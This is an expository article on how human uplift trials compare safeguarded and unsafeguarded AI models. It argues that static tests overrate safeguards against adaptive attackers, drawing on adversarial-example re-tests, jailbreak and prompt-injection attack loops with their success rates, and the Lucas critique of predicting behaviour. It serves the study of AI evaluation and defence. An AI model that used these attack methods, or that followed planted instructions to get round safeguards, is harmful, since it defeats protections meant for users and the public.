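# Adaptive attackers and static safeguards in human uplift evaluations

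## What a safeguarded arm in an uplift trial is

A human uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers divide participants into groups, called arms, give each arm different tools for the same task, and compare the results. AI developers and government institutes run these trials largely to judge the risk of misuse, for example whether a chatbot would bring someone with little training closer to making a biological weapon. For ethical reasons, participants work on a safe stand-in for the harmful task. A safeguarded arm is a group that uses the model with its safeguards on. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to keep the model from helping with misuse.

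"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Security Institute associates the word with bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes between model versions that don't involve human performance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also finds the term poorly defined and argues that its definition should follow from an explicit model of the risk. For misuse trials, a workable definition is how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task compared with the tools they already have.

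### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Suppose 5% of people complete a task without the model and 17% complete it with the model. The uplift is 12 percentage points as a difference (17 − 5) or 3.4 as a ratio (17 / 5). *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio and writes it U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with the AI and H is their performance without it. A value of 1 means the model made no difference.

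The difference and the ratio can rank the same results differently. A rise from 50% to 62% is also 12 points, but its ratio is only 1.24. A rise from 0.5% to 1.7% has the same ratio of 3.4 but adds only 1.2 successes per hundred people. Counting how many extra people could do harm requires the difference, while the ratio is easier to compare across tasks with different scoring.

The ratio is also unstable when few people succeed unaided. In a control group of 100, a rate of 5% is five people. If two of those five had failed, the ratio would have risen from 3.4 to 5.7, while the difference would have risen only from 12 points to 14. With no unaided successes, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a capability that people did not have before. In a small trial, it may be much weaker evidence of that, because a control group of six people will contain no successes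 about three times in four even if the true unaided rate is 5%.

### The arms and what each comparison measures

The trial assigns participants to arms at random. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated or skilled ones might pick the model, and the comparison would mix their ability with the model's help. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so a difference in results too large to be chance comes from the tools. This holds only if the arms stay separate and the tools stay the same. *Principles and Guidelines* warns of control participants who secretly use a model and of developers who update the model during the study.

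The usual control arm has the internet but no AI model, because a would-be attacker already has the internet. Keeping models out of that arm takes a lot of enforcement. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to two arms for eight weeks of laboratory work. In the internet arm, they blocked language models on the study laptops and on the network. Participants could read discussion forums but not post, and they could not use email or messaging. The other arm had the same resources plus models from three leading developers.

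A helpful-only arm uses a version of the model that its developer has trained to answer all requests, with no safeguards. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that removing safeguards lets a trial show more accurately the most that the technology can do. Refusals would hide some of that capability. In its September 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic notes that uplift trials were prone to underperformance caused by refusals. It therefore used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for several scores, though that snapshot also refused occasionally.

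Making a model helpful-only takes more than switching off its filters. Hong and colleagues report that the models in their trial ran without safety classifiers, the separate systems that block dangerous requests, but this does not remove any refusals trained into a model. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, worked with OpenAI's filters disabled for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The launch version of the model still refused one hazardous design task outright, while the helpful-only variant, which SecureBio calls "railfree", carried it out.

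In a safeguarded arm, participants get the model roughly as a customer would. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices several commercial models with safeguards in place and compared these novices with an internet-only group. They had no helpful-only arm, so their data cannot show how much the safeguards reduced uplift, which requires all three arms. If the safeguarded arm in the worked example succeeds 8% of the time, the comparisons are as follows.

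| Comparison | What the gap measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only against internet-only | What the model's full capability adds | 17 − 5 = 12 points |
| Safeguarded against internet-only | What the model adds as released | 8 − 5 = 3 points |
| Helpful-only against safeguarded | What the safeguards take away | 17 − 8 = 9 points |

A developer with these figures could report that its safeguards removed three quarters of the uplift. But the 8% also depends on what the participants did after the model refused to help, and a different group might have done something else.

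### The safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards into three kinds: those that stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, those that keep dangerous users from accessing the system, and those that maintain the other two over time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses all three. Most of that developer's measures have counterparts in current products.

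Refusal training works inside the model. The developer trains the model on written principles so that it declines requests that could contribute to large-scale harm. A refusal by itself hinders the user little, because they can reword the request and try again.

Input and output filters are separate AI systems, usually called classifiers. One reads the request before the model answers, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and miss harmful ones, and developers choose which error they would rather make. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, then retrained the classifier and cut those blocks by about 85%. When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the system passes it to a weaker model, so participants in a safeguarded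 arm with that product would still have some AI help after every block. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes additional classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes, and automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

Identity checks make users prove who they are, so that a banned person cannot easily return under a new name. Developers also use verification to loosen safeguards for vetted scientists.

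Account bans make repeated attempts harder. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer first suspends an account that keeps making suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. Staff review the worst cases and report them to the authorities.

Patching counters jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. A universal jailbreak works for most or all harmful requests in a domain, so many people can reuse one that a single person finds. The hypothetical developer collects jailbreaks from its own monitoring, the internet and a reward scheme, and retrains its models against them every 24 hours.

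A trial can easily miss the slower safeguards in this list. Participants who use accounts supplied by the researchers face no identity check and may not have to worry about being banned. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to fix the model version for the length of a study, which helps isolate a cause but means the system receives no patches. Safeguard testing has a similar gap. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and leave access controls and monitoring after release largely unexamined. GovAI also points out that one model may have different safeguards on different platforms, so "the safeguarded model" can mean several things.

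### How a safeguard evaluation differs from an uplift trial

A safeguard evaluation measures how much effort it takes to get withheld answers, while an uplift trial measures what people achieve with the answers. Unlike an uplift trial, a safeguard evaluation relies on a red team, people whom the developer pays or otherwise rewards to find and report ways past its safeguards. Red-teamers don't need to be able to carry out the harmful task, and they never attempt it.

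In Clymer and colleagues' version, experts on the threat first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-teamer then tries to get as many requests answered as possible. A grader scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This gives one curve per red-teamer, relating the time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of Anthropic's filters, uses a simpler pass mark. Red-teamers look for one method that works on eight target questions, and an answer counts as a success if it earns at least half the score of the unsafeguarded model's answer. They also report how long the method took them to develop.

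Attacker effort is the right measure of a safeguard if developers do not expect to block every attack. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak and aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly. By then, outside testers in a bounty programme had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

The hours needed to get past a safeguard do not directly measure how much harm it prevents. If an evaluation finds that getting a withheld answer takes 20 hours, the safeguard would stop someone who gives up after one hour but hardly delay someone with a year to work. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes calculating the harm prevented by combining red-team results with estimates of what the model can do and who would try to misuse it. A safeguarded arm addresses the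 same question experimentally by having the same people face the safeguards and attempt the task.

### The framework of Vaccaro and colleagues

Vaccaro and colleagues make the most explicit proposal for how many arms an uplift study needs. They object that red-teaming exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely cover what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. They propose at least three arms: people working alone with ordinary tools, the AI system doing the task by itself, and people working with the AI through the interface they would use in real life.

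The AI-alone condition shows whether the human contributes anything. The uplift ratio U is the human-with-AI score divided by the human-alone score. A second ratio, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy, is the human-with-AI score divided by the better of the human-alone and AI-alone scores. When this ratio is above 1, the pair outperforms either one working alone. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a virology trial close to this design, with an internet-only group, a group assisted by the model and a set of runs by the model alone.

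The framework does not distinguish between safeguarded and unsafeguarded models. Taken literally, its third condition is a safeguarded arm, since the interface in real use has safeguards. But the paper's review of earlier studies lists a ratio of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 on planning the acquisition of a bioweapon, and Anthropic ran its acquisition-planning trials with the safeguards removed. The Mythos Preview trial also used a helpful-only version, both for the assisted group and for the solo runs. U can therefore stand for either the first row of the table above (3.4 in the worked example) or the second (1.6).

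Safeguards also distort the AI-alone condition. A model that refuses the task scores zero, as Zhang and colleagues scored refusals in one of their model-only baselines. The synergy ratio then equals the uplift ratio, and any success by the assisted group looks like synergy when it may only show that a person repeated a request the model had refused. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying the opportunity for repeated interaction, so that users can learn and adapt, and they briefly call for studies that compare safety interventions. They do not connect these two recommendations, although a safeguarded arm needs both at once.

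### One refusal, two participants

Two participants in a safeguarded arm ask the model for the same help on the first morning, and both get the same refusal. One closes the chat and goes back to the search engine. The other tries again that afternoon and every day for a week, and gets a full answer on the last day.

Suppose participants who stop succeed as often as the control arm, 5% of the time, and persistent participants, who get past the safeguards, succeed as often as the helpful-only arm, 17% of the time. If 10 in 100 participants are persistent, the safeguarded arm's success rate is 6.2%, and the model seems to add about one percentage point. If 80 in 100 are persistent, the rate is 14.6%, and the same model with the same safeguards seems to add almost ten points.

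The length of the trial matters as much as the recruiting. Participants in the Mythos Preview virology trial had 16 hours of working time. Under a limit like that, someone who needed a week to succeed would be recorded as a failure, indistinguishable from someone who gave up. Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, count something as a misuse attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

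Pay also matters. Most of the people who did Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. The researchers mention this as a reason to trust that the control group did not cheat. That is a valid reason, but the same arrangement gave the other group little reason to keep trying after a refusal. In its 2025 discussion of biological risk, Anthropic lists the actor's persistence among the things that text-based trials leave out. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it only makes the arms equally persistent on average, at whatever level the recruits bring.

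## Why defenses tested on fixed attacks fail against adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the safeguard and to what earlier attempts revealed. A participant who keeps trying after a refusal is a mild example. A static test leaves such people out because the tester runs a fixed set of attacks, chosen without regard to how the safeguard works, and counts the successes. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI systems, have repeatedly taken defenses that did well in their designers' own tests and broken most of them with adaptive attacks.

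### What makes an attack adaptive

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defender has completely specified the defense, using knowledge of that defense and limited only by the threat model. A threat model states what the attacker knows and may do, including whether they can inspect the model's internal workings or only send it requests. If the defender later changes the defense, the tester has to build a new attack that accounts for the change.

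This definition is based on what the attacker knows about the defense's design. Attackers who don't know the design can still learn from outcomes, by watching which requests a filter blocks. Participants in a safeguarded arm may have only these outcomes to learn from.

Freedom to choose between attacks changes a defense's score even when none of the attacks is new. Suppose a tester has two known attacks and ten harmful requests. Each attack gets four requests answered, and the two sets of four do not overlap. Judged by its worst result against a single attack, the defense holds 60% of the time. But an attacker who can try both attacks on every request gets eight answered, so against that person the defense holds only 20% of the time. In symbols, let f(a, x) be 1 if the defense holds when someone uses attack a for request x, and 0 if it fails. The two scores are:

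- one attack for all requests: min over a of [average over x of f(a, x)] = 0.6
- the best attack for each request: average over x of [min over a of f(a, x)] = 0.2

The second score can never be higher than the first. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the second.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The assumption that the attacker knows the defense is older than computers. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. He used "system" to mean the tables, code books and devices that many officers would have to carry. Only the key had to stay secret, and officers could memorise it and change it.

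In its modern form, Kerckhoffs' principle is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly: "the enemy knows the system". Designers may still keep their methods private, as long as security does not depend on that secrecy.

Kerckhoffs also rejected some officers' view that a cipher needed to resist for only three or four hours because wartime orders soon go out of date. He replied that some messages matter for much longer, and that an enemy who has worked out one message can instantly read every later one written with the same key. AI safeguards have the same weakness, because a universal jailbreak takes effort to find but almost none to reuse.

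The comparison with ciphers is limited because a safeguard has no obvious counterpart to the key. A model trained to refuse contains no short secret that its developer can replace. The closest thing is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and an attacker can learn a good deal about their effects just by sending requests. Testers can use Kerckhoffs's principle to decide what to assume about the attacker, but it gives developers little help in building a safeguard that withstands such an attacker.

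### Three rounds of re-testing, 2017 to 2020

The machine learning defenses in the early re-tests protected image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten methods from seven papers for detecting such images. Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know the detector existed and used a stronger general-purpose attack. When Carlini and Wagner tailored an attack to each detector, they evaded all ten. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

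Two of the detectors caught about 98% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker ignored the detectors. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and the detector together, every attack succeeded, and they had to alter the images only about 10% more. Most of the original papers had followed none of Carlini and Wagner's recommendations, which include using the strongest known attacks, testing against an attacker who knows about the detector, and using more than handwritten digits.

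A weak adaptive test can also make a defense look stronger than it is. One detector caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. They worked out why the attack had failed and redesigned it, and 98% of the new images evaded detection. This was the only detector of the ten that they did not consider completely broken, because evading it required altering colour photographs about five times as much as before, though still too little for people to see.

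Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defenses accepted to a leading 2018 conference. The usual attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, a calculation of how each small change to the image would affect the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defenses made this calculation useless, for instance by adding randomness. The usual attacks then failed, and the designers took this as evidence that the classifier was secure. But the harmful alterations still existed, and attackers only needed another way to find them. Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defenses and partly defeated the other. One team had reported that its classifier stayed right on 32.8% of attacked images, but a stronger attack that the team had dismissed as "computationally impossible" reduced that to zero.

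The remaining two defenses, which both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, performed about as well as their designers had claimed. One still classified 47% of attacked images correctly. The other classified only 15% correctly, but its designers had tested it against a strong attack and claimed little more than that.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that designers tested almost no defenses adaptively in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen of the recent defenses they re-tested. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defense but had not changed it to suit their own, so for the new defense it was just another fixed attack. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people must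 tailor adaptive attacks by hand.

Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defenses, but by widely varying margins. One defense dropped to 0% accuracy on its main test. Another, which they had expected to survive because its design and testing looked so sound, fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. They chose the thirteen because each had passed peer review and illustrated a distinct idea, and they reported on all of them, so the result does not come from leaving out failed attacks. It is still not an estimate of how often defenses in general fail. Athalye and colleagues had left out two defenses with mathematical proofs of security, and the record of failure applies mainly to defenses supported only by failed attempts to break them.

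### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Designers of language model defenses repeated this history. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found that designers were again testing on fixed lists of old attacks or running general-purpose attack programs with small budgets. The paper described this as worse than the practice in image classification ten years earlier.

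"The Attacker Moves Second" re-tested twelve defenses. Two aim to stop jailbreaks, and ten aim to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for somebody else, such as an email or a web page. Some of the defenses add warnings to the model's instructions, some train the model on known attacks, and some filter what goes in or out. Two run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

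All the attacks share one loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores the responses, keeps the most promising inputs and uses them to produce the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the target model's internal calculations to choose changes. They found these unreliable for text.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model gets a reward for each partial success, and the reward adjusts its weights.
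- In search, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts.
- In human red-teaming, people do the proposing and judging themselves.

Nasr and colleagues attacked each of twelve defenses with the methods they thought most likely to work. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues got above 90% against most of the twelve. Against the two jailbreak defenses, attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% and 100% of the time.

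They also compared one well-known fixed attack with a search of up to 800 tries per task, on the same set of simulated office and travel tasks. The table shows the share of tasks on which the planted instruction succeeded, for two of the four models they tested.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
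| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marked text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeated request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns are the clearest evidence against static testing. The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against every version of the model, including the one with no defense. A designer who tested only with that attack could have added any of the seven defenses, or none, and reported perfect security. The search revealed differences between them, with success rates from 47% to 81%. PIGuard did comparatively well on both models, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-5 Mini completed from 72% to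 54%.

Feedback alone was enough to defeat MELON most of the time on a Llama model. The search reached a 76% success rate with no information about the defense, and 95% when Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking program full knowledge of how MELON works. Keeping the design secret would have helped a little.

The human part of the study was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both people and the search program attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the program succeeded on 69%. The human result pools all participants' attempts. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations, and the best of them succeeded on 75%, while the other two did worse than the program. Most individual submissions failed, with success rates against defended systems ranging from 0% to 44% in the contest's results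 by model.

Someone who persists can be almost certain to succeed even when the success rate per attempt is this low. If each attempt worked 4% of the time and the attempts were independent, a person who made 50 would have an 87% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failures and also repeat their mistakes, but the calculation shows why the success rate of a single attempt is a poor guide to whether a person will eventually succeed.

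Nasr and colleagues, like the earlier re-testers, did not test every kind of defense. They excluded designs in which the AI agent plans all its actions before it reads anything an attacker could have planted, because attacks on such systems cannot succeed on most of the chosen tasks. These designs suit only some kinds of work, but they are a reason not to treat the failure of all twelve tested defenses as proof that no defense can work.

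### A narrower comparison from 2026

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) offers some evidence on how much adaptation it takes to change a result, though most of the paper is about evaluating software that decides which of several models should answer a request. One part analyses existing records of five AI agents that had loaded add-on instructions with an attack hidden inside. Harm followed in 0.4% of cases where the agent remarked on the hidden attack and in 63% of cases where it did not, so a developer might be tempted to use these remarks as an alarm.

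Bhatti and Vaddina then imagined an attacker who knows which model they face and picks the best of three to six published attack templates. They chose the template using half of the records and measured the effect on the other half. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 22.6% of the attacks in the static condition and 3.0% when the attacker could choose the template. The rates for the other four models did not change, because the static condition already used the template that each of them flagged least.

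This attacker makes only one choice from a short list of existing attacks, so the study provides little evidence about the best an attacker could do. The study also measures a warning sign rather than harm itself. In a simulation where a second model took over whenever the first raised no alarm, the same attacker increased or reduced total harm depending on the second model. The study does show that, for at least one recent model, choosing among old attacks was enough to make a static result badly wrong.

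### The argument, premise by premise

The case against static tests rests on a few premises, and each of them can fail.

A defense in a published paper stays fixed while the attacker works, which is the point of the title *The Attacker Moves Second*. A product's defense is only partly fixed if the developer watches for new jailbreaks and patches them, but it stays fixed in an uplift trial that freezes the model version.

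No service can hide from its users whether it has answered them, and this is all the information an attacker needs to revise a failed attempt and try again. A developer can make this harder by hiding the reasons for refusals and banning people who collect too many.

An attacker can easily change methods against a language model, because doing so only requires writing the request differently. Account bans and identity checks make each attempt harder, but none of the papers that re-tested defenses included these measures.

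One premise is that some attack method works and a search can find it. People often leave this premise unstated, and the other three do not guarantee it. The two image defenses that lived up to their claims in 2018 show that it can be at least partly false. The evidence for it is the many defenses that failed, most of them against techniques that already existed.

If all of this holds, a defense's success against old attacks is weak evidence that it will succeed against new ones. The designer knew about the old attacks and often trained the defense against them. A high score on them shows that the designer dealt with known problems, but an adaptive attacker looks for problems the designer didn't know about.

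Static tests are still useful. If a defense fails one, there is no need to build a stronger attack, as with the six detectors that did badly against an attacker who was unaware of them. A static test also describes fairly well what happens when people copy an old attack from the internet and give up if it does not work. Nasr and colleagues grant that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. Some of the people who might misuse a model are surely unsophisticated, and so are some participants in uplift trials.

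### How far the argument carries over to an uplift trial

The papers that re-test defenses measure whether anyone with ample resources can break them. Nasr and colleagues assume large amounts of computing power and state that they are not studying how hard each defense is to break. Athalye and colleagues hold that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. But in an uplift trial, whether a safeguard takes a novice one day or ten to break is nearly all that matters. A safeguard that specialists always defeat could still remove most of the uplift in a trial of novices, because few of them would defeat it before the trial ended.

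The attackers in these studies also had advantages that a trial participant lacks. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning program received the technical description of each defense, and their search program had access to each filter's confidence scores, while a participant sees only a refusal or an answer. The benchmark also checked automatically whether the planted instruction had taken effect, but a novice who gets laboratory advice out of a model may be unable to tell whether it is right. Finally, one successful attack was enough to beat a benchmark task, whereas a long project needs many answers.

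The main reply is that attackers do not need a specialist's skill if they can use what specialists produce, including automated tools and shared methods. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison, a commercial language model did the rewriting, and when the search succeeded, the median number of tries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defense. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues thought that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but five years later a program outperformed two of the three people who attempted every shared task. Contestants found at least one working attack for every combination, and anyone given those attacks would not have needed the skill to find them. The attacker in *False Floors* only had to choose from a published list.

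This reply answers the objection only partly. Somebody has to set up the search program and define what counts as progress, which is hard for a beginner who cannot judge the answers. An attacker who sends a hundred suspicious requests to a commercial service might also be banned, which is not a risk on a benchmark. Deployed safeguards can also be much harder to bypass than the ones in these studies, as the bounty programme for Fable 5 suggests.

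Sharing a jailbreak helps only while it still works. Daily patching, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, would leave a beginner little time to hear of a jailbreak and use it. Kerckhoffs considered the same remedy for ciphers, changing the key whenever necessary. He thought it essential but warned that an army could not count on doing so throughout a long campaign.

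## The Lucas critique and behavior that changes with the rules

Re-testing a defense shows how hard it is to break. To predict uplift, a developer also needs to know how many people will keep trying. The developer can estimate this from how people behaved under an earlier safeguard, but that behavior may change when the safeguard does. Economists faced the same problem with government policy. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that statistical relationships estimated under one policy reflect people's responses to that policy, so they can shift when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

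Lucas was writing about large statistical models that economists had fitted to past data and used to compare policies. Most of the major models included a version of the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Simulations implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting higher inflation. Lucas agreed that the models forecast the next few quarters well, but he denied that this was evidence about untried policies. He noted that forecasters often re-estimated their equations and adjusted the constants after a run of errors in one direction. These corrections keep short-term forecasts accurate when the underlying relations drift, but they don't show how the relations would change under a new policy.

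### An example with inflation

Suppose unemployment follows this rule, with all figures in per cent:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment. In Lucas's account, sellers produce more when the price of their own product rises because they cannot tell at once whether all prices are rising.

For years, inflation has varied around 2%, and people have expected 2%. An economist fits a line to those years and finds that unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. The line fits perfectly and implies 3% unemployment at 6% inflation. The government raises inflation to 6% and gets 3% unemployment for a while. Then people come to expect 6%, and unemployment returns to 5%. If the government then cut inflation back to 2% before expectations fell, unemployment would rise to 7%.

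The constant 6 in the fitted line was 5 plus half of expected inflation, which depended on policy. The constant therefore only looked like a fixed feature of the economy. Once people expect 6% inflation, it rises to 8.

The slope can change too. In Lucas's model, the sellers' response is proportional to τ² / (σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is a half. If erratic policy then triples σ², the fraction falls to a quarter, because sellers learn that a higher price usually reflects general inflation.

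### The formal statement

Lucas wrote the argument as two equations:

- x_t = G(y_t, λ, η_t)
- y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ(λ), ε_t)

Here y_t is the state of the economy in period t, including unemployment and inflation, and x_t is whatever the government sets, such as a tax rate. The policy rule G links x_t to y_t, with parameters λ and random departures η_t. The function F gives the state of the economy in the next period, with parameters θ that describe people's behaviour and random shocks ε_t.

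The critique replaces the constant θ of earlier models with θ(λ). A change of policy then changes both what the government does, x_t, and how people behave, θ. A forecast that holds θ fixed includes only the first effect. In the inflation example, λ is the average inflation rate the government aims for, and θ is the intercept of the fitted line. Once people have adjusted to the policy, θ(λ) = 5 + 0.5λ.

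The second effect can be large, and it can strengthen a policy as well as weaken it. Earlier economists had estimated how much a tax credit for new equipment would raise investment, assuming that firms would treat the credit as permanent. But a firm that expects a credit to disappear has a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect of a credit that firms treat as permanent. He expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce this figure somewhat.

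Lucas thought that when a government makes a series of unexplained decisions, people learn the new pattern slowly and their response is unpredictable. He concluded that forecasters could hope to estimate θ(λ) only if the government announced its rule and people understood it.

### Quitting after a refusal

For a safeguarded model, y_t is the user's progress on the task, and x_t is the system's action (answer, refuse or ban). λ is the safeguards' settings, and θ is the user's habits, such as how likely they are to quit after a refusal. A developer who measures the share of users who quit under one filter and uses it to predict uplift under a stricter one assumes that θ stays fixed.

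The following figures are invented. Each attempt to get past a filter takes ten minutes and works 30% of the time, so an answer takes about 33 minutes on average. Of 100 participants, 60 think the answer is worth that much time, and the other 40 quit at the first refusal. The developer then installs a filter that only 5% of attempts get past, which raises the average to 200 minutes. Only 15 participants think the answer is worth 200 minutes, so the share who quit rises from 40% to 85%. In symbols:

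share who quit = share of people for whom b < c / p

where b is the longest time a person would spend on getting the answer, c is the time per attempt, and p is the chance that an attempt works.

A developer who applied the old 40% to the new filter would expect 60 persistent users instead of 15 and would underrate the filter. A change in the stakes can cause the opposite error. Participants on an hourly wage gain little from one more answer, while someone who has spent months planning an attack might spend several weeks trying to get one. Neither filter would make that person quit, so a developer who applied the trial's 85% to such people would greatly overrate the filter.

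The calculation also assumes that people know p. Just after the change, users still expect three attempts in ten to work, so about 60 of them keep going until they learn otherwise. A short trial might record only this early behaviour. If a developer patches its safeguards every day without announcing the changes, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, users never know the current rule. This is close to the situation Lucas thought nobody could forecast. Secrecy may still help stop attackers, but it makes their behaviour harder to predict.

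Old data can still be useful. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) explains that the critique applies when people see a change as a new regime rather than as a disturbance within a stable one. By that standard, the old share might be an adequate estimate for a retrained filter that blocks slightly more requests, but it would be a poor one after the developer introduced identity checks.

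### What might stay stable

Economists responded to Lucas by looking for "deep" parameters, such as tastes and technology, that policy does not change. They could then use these to predict behaviour under a new policy. In the filter example, b is such a parameter. The same 100 people with the same patience account for both the 40% and the 85%.

For a would-be attacker, the factors that might stay the same when safeguards change are skill, budget, goals and available alternatives. A new filter does not change how much biology someone knows, but repeated attempts may make them better at getting past filters. Their money and free time depend mostly on other things, though how much they spend depends partly on their chances of success. Goals are probably the most stable, although someone who keeps failing may settle for a lesser aim. Alternatives, such as other models or a helpful expert, don't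 depend on one developer's filter, but they change whenever other companies release or restrict a product. They also affect how soon a blocked user moves elsewhere.

None of these is stable against every possible change. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2007) quotes the economist Leonid Hurwicz's remark that structure "is relative to the domain of modifications anticipated". Patience may stay the same when the filter changes but rise when researchers add a bonus for success. A trial with a single safeguard setting also cannot show which of its results would carry over to another setting. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) makes the same point about economics, that data from one regime cannot establish that a parameter would stay the same under another.

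### How large the shifts are

Economists accept the logic of the critique more readily than its practical importance. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated economies in which people look ahead and the central bank changes its rule halfway through. He took the rule changes from three published estimates of how American monetary policy had shifted since the 1960s. He then fitted a simple model that ignored expectations to thousands of simulated 60-year histories. The estimated relations hardly changed, and a standard test for a shift in behaviour, with a 5% false-alarm rate, detected one in about 6% of histories in the typical case and 16% at most.

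Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested models against American data from 1966 to 1997. Forward-looking models, which are meant to escape the Lucas critique, failed tests of stability across known changes in policy. A simpler backward-looking model passed them, although it showed some instability when the break date was not specified in advance.

One reply is that these tests were too weak. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, point out that the usual tests assume random errors of the same size before and after a policy change. A new policy can also change the size of the errors, and ignoring this hides shifts in behaviour. When Lubik and Surico allowed for it, they found evidence for the critique in simulated and American data. Vansteenberghe adds a later interpretation of the Phillips curve, that it flattened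 because central banks changed their rules and became better at stabilising inflation. The critique would then have been visible in the data all along.

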